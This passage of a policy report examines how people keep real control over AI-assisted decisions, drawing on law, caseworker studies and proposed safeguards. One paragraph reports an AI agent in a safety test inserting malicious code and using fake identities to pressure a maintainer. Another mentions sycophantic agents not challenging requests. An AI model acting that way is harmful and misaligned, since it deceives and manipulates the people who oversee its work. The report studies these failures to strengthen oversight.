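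Leaders who see this happening may be unable to stop it alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement more likely. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose influence over what the economy is for, while in the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food.

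This argument is troubling even if every AI does what its owner wants. In the model, *α* could be close to 1 in every company while the companies drift away from what most people want, and more obedient AI would not help with that.

The strength of the argument depends on whether competition punishes every organisation that keeps people in charge. Laws that bind all competitors can remove the penalty for being careful, as safety rules do in aviation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same economic power will be used to weaken such laws, though nobody yet knows how often that would succeed.

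The argument also assumes that being needed protects people, which is doubtful. Weber pointed out that slaves were indispensable wherever free people refused to work, yet they had no power. If work alone never gave people power, losing it may matter less than losing votes, property and the ability to organise. But slavery also shows how badly things can go for people who lack them, so this objection mostly changes what people should try to protect.

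*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a future in which people keep their votes and offices while AI systems make the decisions. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. These dates follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not much use as a forecast.

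### The case that leaders stay in control

For centuries, leaders have governed experts who knew more than they did. Few defence ministers could design a submarine, and few presidents could run a central bank. Weber described how rulers coped by putting rival experts on councils, having them argue in front of each other, and keeping the final decision for themselves. Frederick William I of Prussia rarely attended his ministers' meetings but had considerable influence through his notes in the margins of their reports.

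This approach can work with AI if the experts really disagree and the leader hears from people outside the system. Several copies of one model make a poor council because they tend to make the same choices, as they did in the farm trial. Human experts sometimes refuse an order or warn that it will fail, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A leader who is used to frank officials might mistake its silence for agreement.

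A leader can also dismiss a bad adviser, as JPMorgan did with two at once. But JPMorgan manages more than $7 trillion and could build its own replacement, which most of ISS's roughly 3,000 clients could not. The threat to dismiss an AI adviser is credible only if the organisation still holds its own data and another system can take over without months of disruption. Someone must also be able to tell whether the new adviser is better. A ministry that can't judge the budget either system proposes may switch to the one that writes more persuasively.

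Comparing advisers is easier than judging one alone, because their disagreements show what to check. If two AI systems forecast hospital spending and one forecast is a third higher than the other, a minister can ask both systems which assumption explains the gap. For this to work, the systems must be independent of each other, and the minister must have time to resolve the disagreement. Otherwise the minister may approve whichever answer is more convenient.

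Delegation can itself be a use of authority. A minister who lets an AI settle thousands of small grants so that she can spend a month on the health service has decided what matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the approach of superiors who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, and who deliberately leave the rest to subordinates even when they could overrule them. An investor who instructs an adviser to vote against every pay rise above a set limit has likewise kept control of the policy.

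*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) turns this into a procedure. The organisation leaves the AI's recommendation unchanged and adjusts its weight relative to an established process. It updates that weight as outside evidence about the AI's reliability changes, and relies much less on the AI's stated confidence. A ministry could, for instance, let the AI decide small grants only while independent audits keep finding few errors.

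A leader who delegates decisions in this way keeps authority only if they could take those decisions back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that extensive delegation could end in permanent disempowerment, but argue that delegation alone isn't enough to establish it. People may still have effective decision rights, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A minister who hands over grant decisions can meet all these conditions fairly easily, because the staff who used to decide on grants may still work at the ministry and a month of bad grants will not ruin the country.

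The conditions are much harder to meet for the whole budget. The minister has to know which questions are important before delegating the rest, but the AI's summary may leave one out, as happened with the flood defences. The minister also needs evidence of failure that doesn't come from the AI, and on questions of strategy that evidence may arrive too late for anyone to take the work back.

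## Public officials with the final say: legal rules and observed practice

The law often requires a human to make the final decision about a person's benefits, so the official responsible may not be free to hand it to an AI system, as a minister can with parts of a budget. Officials have made such decisions with software recommendations for years, and researchers have compared the recommendations with what the officials decided. These studies are some of the best evidence on how people in government use the final say, though nearly all of them concern decisions about individuals.

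### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can usually still contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

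Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an authority could argue that it doesn't apply if an official clicks "approve" on every refusal that a computer produces. Regulators reject this argument. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Reviewers must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The British regulator has said that a decision stays within Article 22 even if a human has rubber-stamped it.

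In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision.

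The court looked at real rather than formal authority. Its ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by giving the final decision to someone who nearly always follows the score. But the court did not set a percentage at which a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score.

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority issued guidance intended to make the test more practical. The guidance tells organisations to look at the people who review decisions, the design of the technology, the working process and how managers supervise all of these. Reviewers who are short of time, lack knowledge or face a confusing screen may contribute very little, even if they are fully entitled to disagree.

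Britain changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act clarifies that a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also allows more automation, because the general restriction now covers only significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations can automate other decisions if they offer safeguards, including human review on request.

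### The AI Act and its competent overseers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a welfare benefit or asylum. *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still have it, and the article doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

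The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

Organisations that use a high-risk system have their own duty, under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues thought an effective overseer needs. But the article doesn't define competence or specify how to test or maintain it. If a caseworker was an expert when appointed but has accepted the system's recommendations for the five years since, the authority could say that she is still competent, and a court would have little in the article to help it decide whether she is.

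None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as welfare and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date may remain exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers such systems only once their design changes significantly.

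The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties and weakened a related one. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the regulation, they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The specific requirement for competent overseers in Article 26 remains.

Few of these rules cover high-level decisions. Article 22 concerns decisions about individual people, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include drawing up a state budget or choosing a company's strategy. A family that loses its housing benefit may have a legal right to meaningful human review, but these laws probably don't require anyone to have read an AI's recommendation to halve spending on housing benefits before a minister signs it.

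On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on this when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Such a commitment could in principle cover ministers and generals as well as caseworkers. It would face the same difficulty as Article 22, because governments would have to agree on what counts as control.

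### Polish clerks who rarely disagreed

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a scoring system that used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups by how close they seemed to finding work. A person's group determined what help they could get. About two-thirds went into the middle group, which received most of the resources. Around 30% went into the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

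The system was supposed to advise clerks, who could change its decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to early figures, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks had too little time to consider the decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. They therefore had reasons to accept a decision whether or not they agreed with it.

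Job centres accepted the profiling even though, in an official evaluation, 44% called it useless in their daily work and 80% said it should change.

The 1% figure may also understate clerks' influence. They conducted the interview that produced part of the score, and had to match each answer to a fixed list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who thought someone belonged in a different group could perhaps choose a different option, which the figures would not show as an override. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations, but gives no figures.

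Practice also varied widely between offices. In many areas the computer's score effectively settled the decision, while in others it was only part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all influenced how well frontline staff could oversee it. Earlier research had mainly attributed over-reliance on such systems to the limits of human thinking. If the workplace matters as well, warning clerks about automation bias will do little when they have ten minutes per person and work under a nervous manager.

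### A hotline where staff doubted the wrong scores

Staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more success. They decide which reports to investigate, and a computer program gives them a score for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, and the staff didn't know. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that staff were less likely to follow the program when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

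The staff had information that didn't come from the score. They had heard the caller's account, which the program did not use, and they could look up the family's records themselves. A low score for a family with a long and worrying history might have looked odd to them. The finance minister in the earlier example had no independent information, because the system that dropped the flood defences also wrote the briefing.

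The fault produced known errors in real cases, seen by staff who weren't expecting them, which is rare outside a laboratory. Many of the staff reacted in the right direction, though staff also still followed some of the wrong scores. The study was not an experiment, and it doesn't show that children were safer as a result.

### Swiss caseworkers and a forecast that changed their priorities

An algorithm can also influence officials without recommending anything. In 2013 and 2014, job centres in the Swiss canton of Fribourg tested a program that predicted how long each newly unemployed person would take to find work, with the aim of helping those at risk of long unemployment early. Arni and Körtner (2026) analysed the results for 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*. Each caseworker saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases,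 so the two halves should otherwise have been similar.

Caseworkers did the opposite of what the canton wanted. They were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month when the program predicted a short spell of unemployment, and they gave no extra attention to people with long predicted spells. The job seekers with short predicted spells then found work faster, with no sign of lower pay afterwards.

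A preference for easy cases doesn't seem to explain the extra meetings, because when caseworkers didn't see the program's prediction, they gave no more meetings to people they personally expected to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner suggest that the prediction gave supervisors a standard to judge caseworkers by. If someone is still unemployed after six months, a caseworker can normally say that it was a difficult case, but that excuse is weaker if the program had predicted two months.

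In a simple version of their model, a caseworker who wants to avoid blame has to shorten the expected spell by at least:

*required reduction* = 1 − (*supervisor's benchmark* / *spell the caseworker expects*)

Suppose supervisors use the prediction as the benchmark. If the program predicts 60 days and the caseworker expects 80, the caseworker has to shorten the spell by 25%, which a few extra meetings might achieve. If the program still predicts 60 days but the caseworker expects 300, the spell would have to fall by 80%, so extra effort looks pointless. If the program predicts 200 days and the caseworker expects 80, the caseworker is under no pressure. This matches what happened, since extra meetings were most common when both expected a short spell.

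The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how supervisors reacted to the predictions, and other motives could produce the same pattern. The predictions were also very poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses. Officials might have responded differently to a better program, though it is worrying that such a weak one changed whom they chose to help.

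The Fribourg trial tested the effect of seeing a prediction, so it can't show whether caseworkers were right to override one. The caseworkers kept full control by the usual legal tests, because the program didn't recommend any action.

### Swedish caseworkers and the cost of disagreeing

A Swedish study comes closest to measuring whether human discretion improves decisions. Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to recommend whether a jobseeker should search alone or join a programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation and then decide. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined 130,705 of these decisions, made by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

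Job seekers picked a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they would get, so caseworkers who often overrode the algorithm saw much the same kinds of people as those who rarely did. This made it possible to compare the two groups of caseworkers fairly.

Caseworkers overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average. Job seekers whose caseworkers overrode it at that rate were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to have a full-time job six months later than those whose caseworkers never did. After twelve months the difference was no longer clear.

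Rambjer also tested how well caseworkers reserved help for the job seekers who needed it. If caseworkers choose well, the people they leave to search alone should be able to find work without help. The table compares how many of these people had found full-time work within six months. The share of job seekers left to search alone is the same in every row.

| Who chose the people to search alone | Share in work, compared with a random choice |
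|---|---|
| the original algorithm | 2.8 percentage points higher |
| the algorithm as the agency used it | 1.8 points higher |
| the caseworkers | 0.5 points higher |

Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the version of the algorithm the agency used, even though the algorithm was not very good. By the agency's own figures, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

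However, managers caused almost as much of the shortfall as caseworkers did. The agency had added rules that made it harder to enter a programme early in a spell of unemployment, which moved places from people at high risk who had just lost their jobs to people who had been unemployed for longer. That may have been a reasonable political choice, but it worsened the result on this measure by a full point. A law about the caseworker's final say would not have affected the agency's rules.

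Caseworkers sometimes relied on good information when they overrode the algorithm, but they also used their discretion for purposes other than predicting who needed help. They had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search help. When they wrote that the person was likely to find work anyway, the person did so more often than the average job seeker. The share who found work was higher still when the person already had some work or was about to start a job, which the algorithm may not have known. When the caseworker gave way because the job seeker didn't want to take part, the share who found work was 32 percentage points below average.

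One of those purposes may have been fairness. The algorithm recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants but only 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a much larger gap than differences in their chances of finding work could justify. Caseworkers sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of the Swedish-born. The change seemed to favour the Swedish-born, but their employment fell, while employment among immigrants stayed the same. A programme takes up time that people could spend looking for a job, so being sent to one is not always an advantage.

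Another problem was that the algorithm predicted who was likely to stay unemployed, not who would gain most from a programme. Even a perfect forecast of unemployment can lead to poor decisions about whom to enrol. A budget system could make the same mistake by sending flood money to the town most likely to flood, when a cheaper wall in another town would protect more homes.

### Why an override rate needs a direction

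Override rates alone don't show how well officials supervised their systems. Swedish officials overrode theirs 13.5% of the time and Polish officials 1%. The Polish figure looks like rubber-stamping, given what clerks said about time and fear. But the higher Swedish rate came with slightly worse results, and nobody measured whether the few Polish overrides were good.

The average also combines two very different rates. Caseworkers departed from the Swedish algorithm's recommendation about 9% of the time when it recommended that someone search alone, and 54% of the time when it recommended a programme. Part of the 54% may not reflect disagreement, because Rambjer had to infer most decisions from whether the person started a programme within three months, and some people may not have turned up.

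Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often reject an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and so detain more people than the algorithm would. Some judges have also been harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. These judges are not rubber-stamping the algorithm's advice, but many of the defendants they detain would have been better off if the judges had followed it.

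Some regulators suggest treating a decision as fully automated if the human agrees with the system too often. An organisation can pass this test by encouraging its staff to disagree more, even at random. To learn something from an override rate, an authority has to know which recommendations its officials rejected, why, and what happened to the people concerned.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system used in the war in Gaza. They said that it rated how likely people there were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Officers approved the targets, but one said he spent about 20 seconds on each and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from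 being a stamp of approval".

According to the article, officers mainly used those 20 seconds to check whether the target was a man. They reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. This check would catch cases where the system had picked a woman, but it couldn't distinguish a fighter from a male relative, a police officer or someone who now had the fighter's old phone.

The Israeli army disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts had to examine independently whether each target was lawful. In December 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that senior Israeli officers had been arguing about whether AI recommendations got enough scrutiny and whether the focus on AI had weakened the army's other intelligence skills. The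 army again defended its use of AI, saying it made intelligence work more accurate.

The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check how typical the 20 seconds were. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to about human approval, because an army can require officers to examine each target independently even when they have far too many targets to do so. Records of how long each approval took and what the officer opened before giving it would help to settle the question, but the army has not published any.

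The AI Act would not help here even after 2027, because it exempts military systems.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Green thinks laws requiring human oversight may do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. His first objection is that people can't reliably do what any of these rules require. People follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and explanations of how an algorithm works often make them trust it more even when it is wrong. In one trial, police in London believed matches from a facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were.

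Green's second objection is that the rules make bad systems look acceptable. If an algorithm is too unreliable to decide alone, he argues, the government should improve it or stop using it. Adding a person who can't correct its errors lets the government go ahead anyway, and that person can take the blame when something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

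In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may be used only when it changes nothing, since it has to change some sentences to improve them.

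The later Swedish study supports the first objection. Caseworkers with real discretion and no obvious reason to be afraid still did slightly worse than a mediocre algorithm. The Allegheny hotline is the best evidence against that objection, and Green mentions it as an exception. Rambjer also cites a trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills in which people and an algorithm together improved decisions in social services. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, though these successes don't show that oversight usually works. The hotline staff had their own information about each family, and the errors they faced were large enough to conflict with it. Green is probably right about reviewers who have neither advantage.

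The second objection is harder to test. Green gives good examples of officials using human oversight as a defence, but to show that the rules lead governments to adopt worse systems, someone would have to compare places that have the rules with places that don't. Without the rules, some governments might have adopted the same systems and left nobody able to object. Green doesn't want that either. He wants agencies to justify in writing their decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval before they start using it.

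Poland gives some support to both sides. The clerks' right to override the scoring system protected few people and didn't prevent criticism of the system. The country's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The human rights commissioner took it to the constitutional court, which ruled against it in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had decided what personal data it could use. The successful argument didn't concern wrong scores or the clerks who approved them. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

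### From caseworkers to ministers

The percentages in these studies don't show how often a minister would override an AI. Rambjer could judge the caseworkers because they made thousands of similar decisions about similar people, and the results were known within months. Budgets are too infrequent, and their results take too long to appear, for anyone to judge a finance minister in the same way.

The studies are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. The Swiss result could easily recur at the top of a government. If an AI publishes a forecast that one reform will succeed within a year and another will take ten, the cabinet may put its effort into the first because failure there would be embarrassing, even though the second might need the help more. This could happen without the AI recommending anything or anyone being overruled.

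Ministers should also have some advantages over caseworkers. They don't need a supervisor's permission to disagree, and they can spend weeks on one decision. Most importantly, they can change the system instead of correcting its output one case at a time. A Polish clerk who thought the scoring was unfair could at most move one person to another group, while the labour minister could have changed the scoring for everyone. But a minister who chose, announced and paid for the system has a motive to believe that it works.

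The minister's own staff are in a weaker position. They will have to check the budget system's thousands of spending lines before the minister sees a summary, and they will have superiors, deadlines and a queue of other files. Their work will be much more like that of job centre staff than that of a minister. If changing a line means writing a memo to justify it while accepting one takes a click, they will probably change very few, judging by the Polish figures.

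Green's proposal also moves the problem to a higher level. A government could ask an AI to prepare the high-level decisions about whether to adopt an algorithm and whether the evidence for it is good enough. The public review he recommends would then depend on people outside the ministry who have their own evidence. In Poland those people were auditors, judges and campaigners, and it took them about four years to get a ruling.

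## Ways to keep people able and free to refuse

A ministry would do better to have staff who can refuse a bad recommendation before it takes effect than to wait years for outsiders to intervene, as happened in Poland. Staff would need to notice that something was wrong and have enough time, support and alternatives to act on it. Regulators, researchers and companies have proposed ways to help with both. They have tested some on doctors and ordinary volunteers, with mixed results, but there is very little evidence from people who make high-level decisions.

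### Compulsory practice

The most direct way to keep skills from fading is to make people use them. Gan and Gan report that reactor operators in the United States keep an active licence only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take a yearly operating test and rehearse certain emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

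These rules are easy to enforce because they count shifts and landings, but the count doesn't show whether people are practising the right skill. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had no good way to tell how often they did. The evidence that recent practice helps pilots is observational, so the link may arise because pilots who like flying by hand both practise more and are better at it.

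Seven 8-hour shifts are 56 hours, or about 11% of a quarter of 40-hour weeks. A ministry's analysts could spend that long building budgets by hand, though no minister could. Each quarter, an analyst might draw one department at random, work out its budget from the original bids, and only then look at the AI's version. The draw should be random because people would otherwise tend to pick a department they already understand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends keeping a share of decisions for people so that they stay engaged and skilled.

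The ministry would have to decide whether the analyst's version takes effect. If it does, a department may get a worse budget for the sake of training, but if it never does, analysts may not take the exercise seriously. The ministry could compromise by using the analyst's version only for small programmes, where it can correct a mistake the following year.

Company directors, who may meet only six times a year, could learn more from a simulated crisis. They might spend a morning responding to a hostile takeover bid with the AI switched off, or with a wrong sales forecast hidden in the AI's briefing. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which deliberate practice on simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A simulation can show directors whether they spotted the wrong forecast, but not whether their response would have saved the company. The training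 also has to come before a real crisis, because skills keep fading until it takes effect.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Practice alone doesn't show whether reviewers still catch mistakes, and reviewers who almost never see a mistake may stop looking. Airports deal with both problems by using software that occasionally inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. If the operator reports the item, a message explains that it was not real, and a different message appears if the operator misses it. The airport gets a record of how much each operator catches, and operators see far more threats than passengers actually bring.

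*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends the same test for people who approve the work of AI agents. It also suggests having reviewers judge old cases with plenty of time and resources to establish the right answers, then measuring how many errors people catch under a normal workload. Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) proposes that any executive who relies on human review should have to show how often reviewers catch planted errors.

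Planted errors can also give an official a reason to check. In the earlier grants example, with errors in 1% of files, a check was worth only €30 to the official and took €200 worth of time. Suppose the ministry plants errors in another 6% of files, and missing one causes the official the same €5,000 worth of trouble as missing a real one. A check is then worth €210 to the official. However, officials spend hours on fake files, and they may feel some resentment if they think their employer is setting traps.

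Planting an error in a strategic proposal is much harder than planting a gun in a suitcase. The error has to be believable but definitely wrong, and it must do no harm if nobody finds it. If the ministry plants a budget that puts railways ahead of flood defences, a minister who approves it hasn't failed the test, because that may be a sensible priority. The ministry could instead count a hospital twice, leave out a large bid or use an interest rate that contradicts its stated source. A reviewer who finds these errors is good at checking facts, but may still be a poor judge of strategy.

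Asking people to assess old proposals with known results comes closer to testing their judgement. A ministry could give officials a disguised version of a plan that failed in another country and ask what worries them about it. But a good plan can fail through bad luck, and people who know it failed may think its faults were more obvious than they were.

Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors also requires planting many of them. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. A ministry can hide a hundred errors among thousands of spending lines, as long as somebody keeps a list and removes them all before the minister signs, but it can't hide that many among three budgets.

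### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

In the farm trial, the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. One remedy is to require people to commit to a position before they see the agent's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for measures that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think.

For several years the best-known evidence was encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them. The analysis covered 199 people.

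| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow bad advice, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. It made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, although that difference could be due to chance. People found the forced versions more complex, and those who enjoy hard thinking got most of the benefit. The three methods didn't differ clearly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two.

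A trial published in November 2026 is more discouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI helping them had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it worse in steps. It classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs.

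Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. In those last ten, people who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

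The people who decided first often gave up a correct answer. Their initial answers did not clearly get worse during the trial, but their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Nearly half of the trial's participants had no professional experience, and few real systems go from 90% to 0% within forty cases. In the last ten cases, the sound and picture also came from different recordings, so the trial can't show which problem mainly caused the poor results there. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution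 Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can make people perform worse. Forming a view first therefore doesn't reliably protect the person who does it.

Recording people's first answers before they see the AI's may be more useful to the organisation than to the individual. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The doctors' first answers will match the AI's in 70% of cases. If the AI starts getting everything wrong, the match drops to 25%. A single doctor may blame the disagreements on their own poor hearing, but a hospital that records hundreds of first answers would see that something had changed. Similarly, a ministry could have officials write down a rough estimate for each large bid before they open the AI's figure.

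### Fewer questions and better briefings

Reviewers can examine each decision more carefully when they have fewer to review. An official who reviews 500 files in a 40-hour week has less than five minutes for each, while one who reviews 20 has two hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats human attention as limited and argues that the safest system refers fewer decisions to people than it could.

Somebody has to choose which decisions go to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. In a finance ministry, the rules might forbid the sale of public land, allow routine adjustments for inflation and send every hospital closure to the minister. If the rules treat too much as routine,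 bad decisions will go through unseen. People should therefore write the rules and regularly inspect a random sample of the actions the filter allows.

People may also need more choices than yes or no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's platform for AI agents can return control to a person, who changes the details of an action or adds information before it goes ahead. A minister with a similar option could put the flood defences back into a budget without rejecting the rest. Being able to make changes may also make the work more satisfying. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people who checked an AI's marking wanted to contribute something meaningful.

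On a judgement call, the minister could ask the AI for the strongest case for each option. In the farm trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might disagree with it, so the analysts would have learned something new from a second argument, which would have taken almost no effort to produce. But there is little evidence that hearing both sides is enough. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, people who read a debate did no better than people with no help. Two well-written arguments can also distract from a third option, such as a cheaper wall in another town.

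Independent briefings help because the AI may otherwise supply all the evidence for its own proposal. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test with some safety filters switched off, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but a human reviewer caught it. Neely's *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (2026) concludes from this that approvers need information that doesn't come from the agent. It is encouraging that someone refused under pressure, but the incident also shows that several voices in favour of a proposal may have one source. A ministry can get some protection by collecting figures from departments and auditors through a channel the AI can't write to. This takes staff time and gives up some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

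### Rival AI advisers

A ministry could also put the same question to several AI systems. The mathematical argument for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of independent judges is right more often than any one of them if each is right more than half the time.

Suppose three AI advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. All three agree in 52% of cases, and when they do, they are right 98% of the time. The minister's staff can then concentrate on the other 48%. But if the three advisers always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and are right only 80% of the time. The minister can't tell from a single unanimous answer whether the advisers' mistakes are unrelated or identical.

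*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies this theory to people who consult several AI systems, but it relies on derivations and simulations rather than experiments. A ministry could measure how much its advisers' errors overlap by giving them old forecasting questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. That wouldn't work for the choice between flood defences and a railway, where the ministry could count only how often the advisers share a preference.

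### Decisions that are easier to undo

All the remedies above rely on somebody judging a recommendation well. A ministry can depend less on that judgement if it changes the decision so that mistakes do less harm.

Suppose an AI recommends a €100 million programme that has a 20% chance of being worthless. If the ministry starts everywhere at once, it loses €20 million on average. It could instead spend €10 million on a year-long trial in one region, which would expose 70% of worthless programmes. The average loss then falls to €7.4 million, but a good programme reaches the other regions a year later. Assuming the trial never makes a good programme look bad, it is worth running if a year of the full programme's benefits is worth less than about €17.5 million.

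Small trials remain useful even when the AI is far better at analysis than anyone in the ministry, because officials don't have to understand its analysis, only measure the results independently. Trials don't help with decisions that can't start small, such as a merger, or with those that take ten years to show results. Somebody must also have the power to stop a trial. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists what stopping AI agents requires, including the ability to pause their work, take away their access to tools and undo changes they have prepared.

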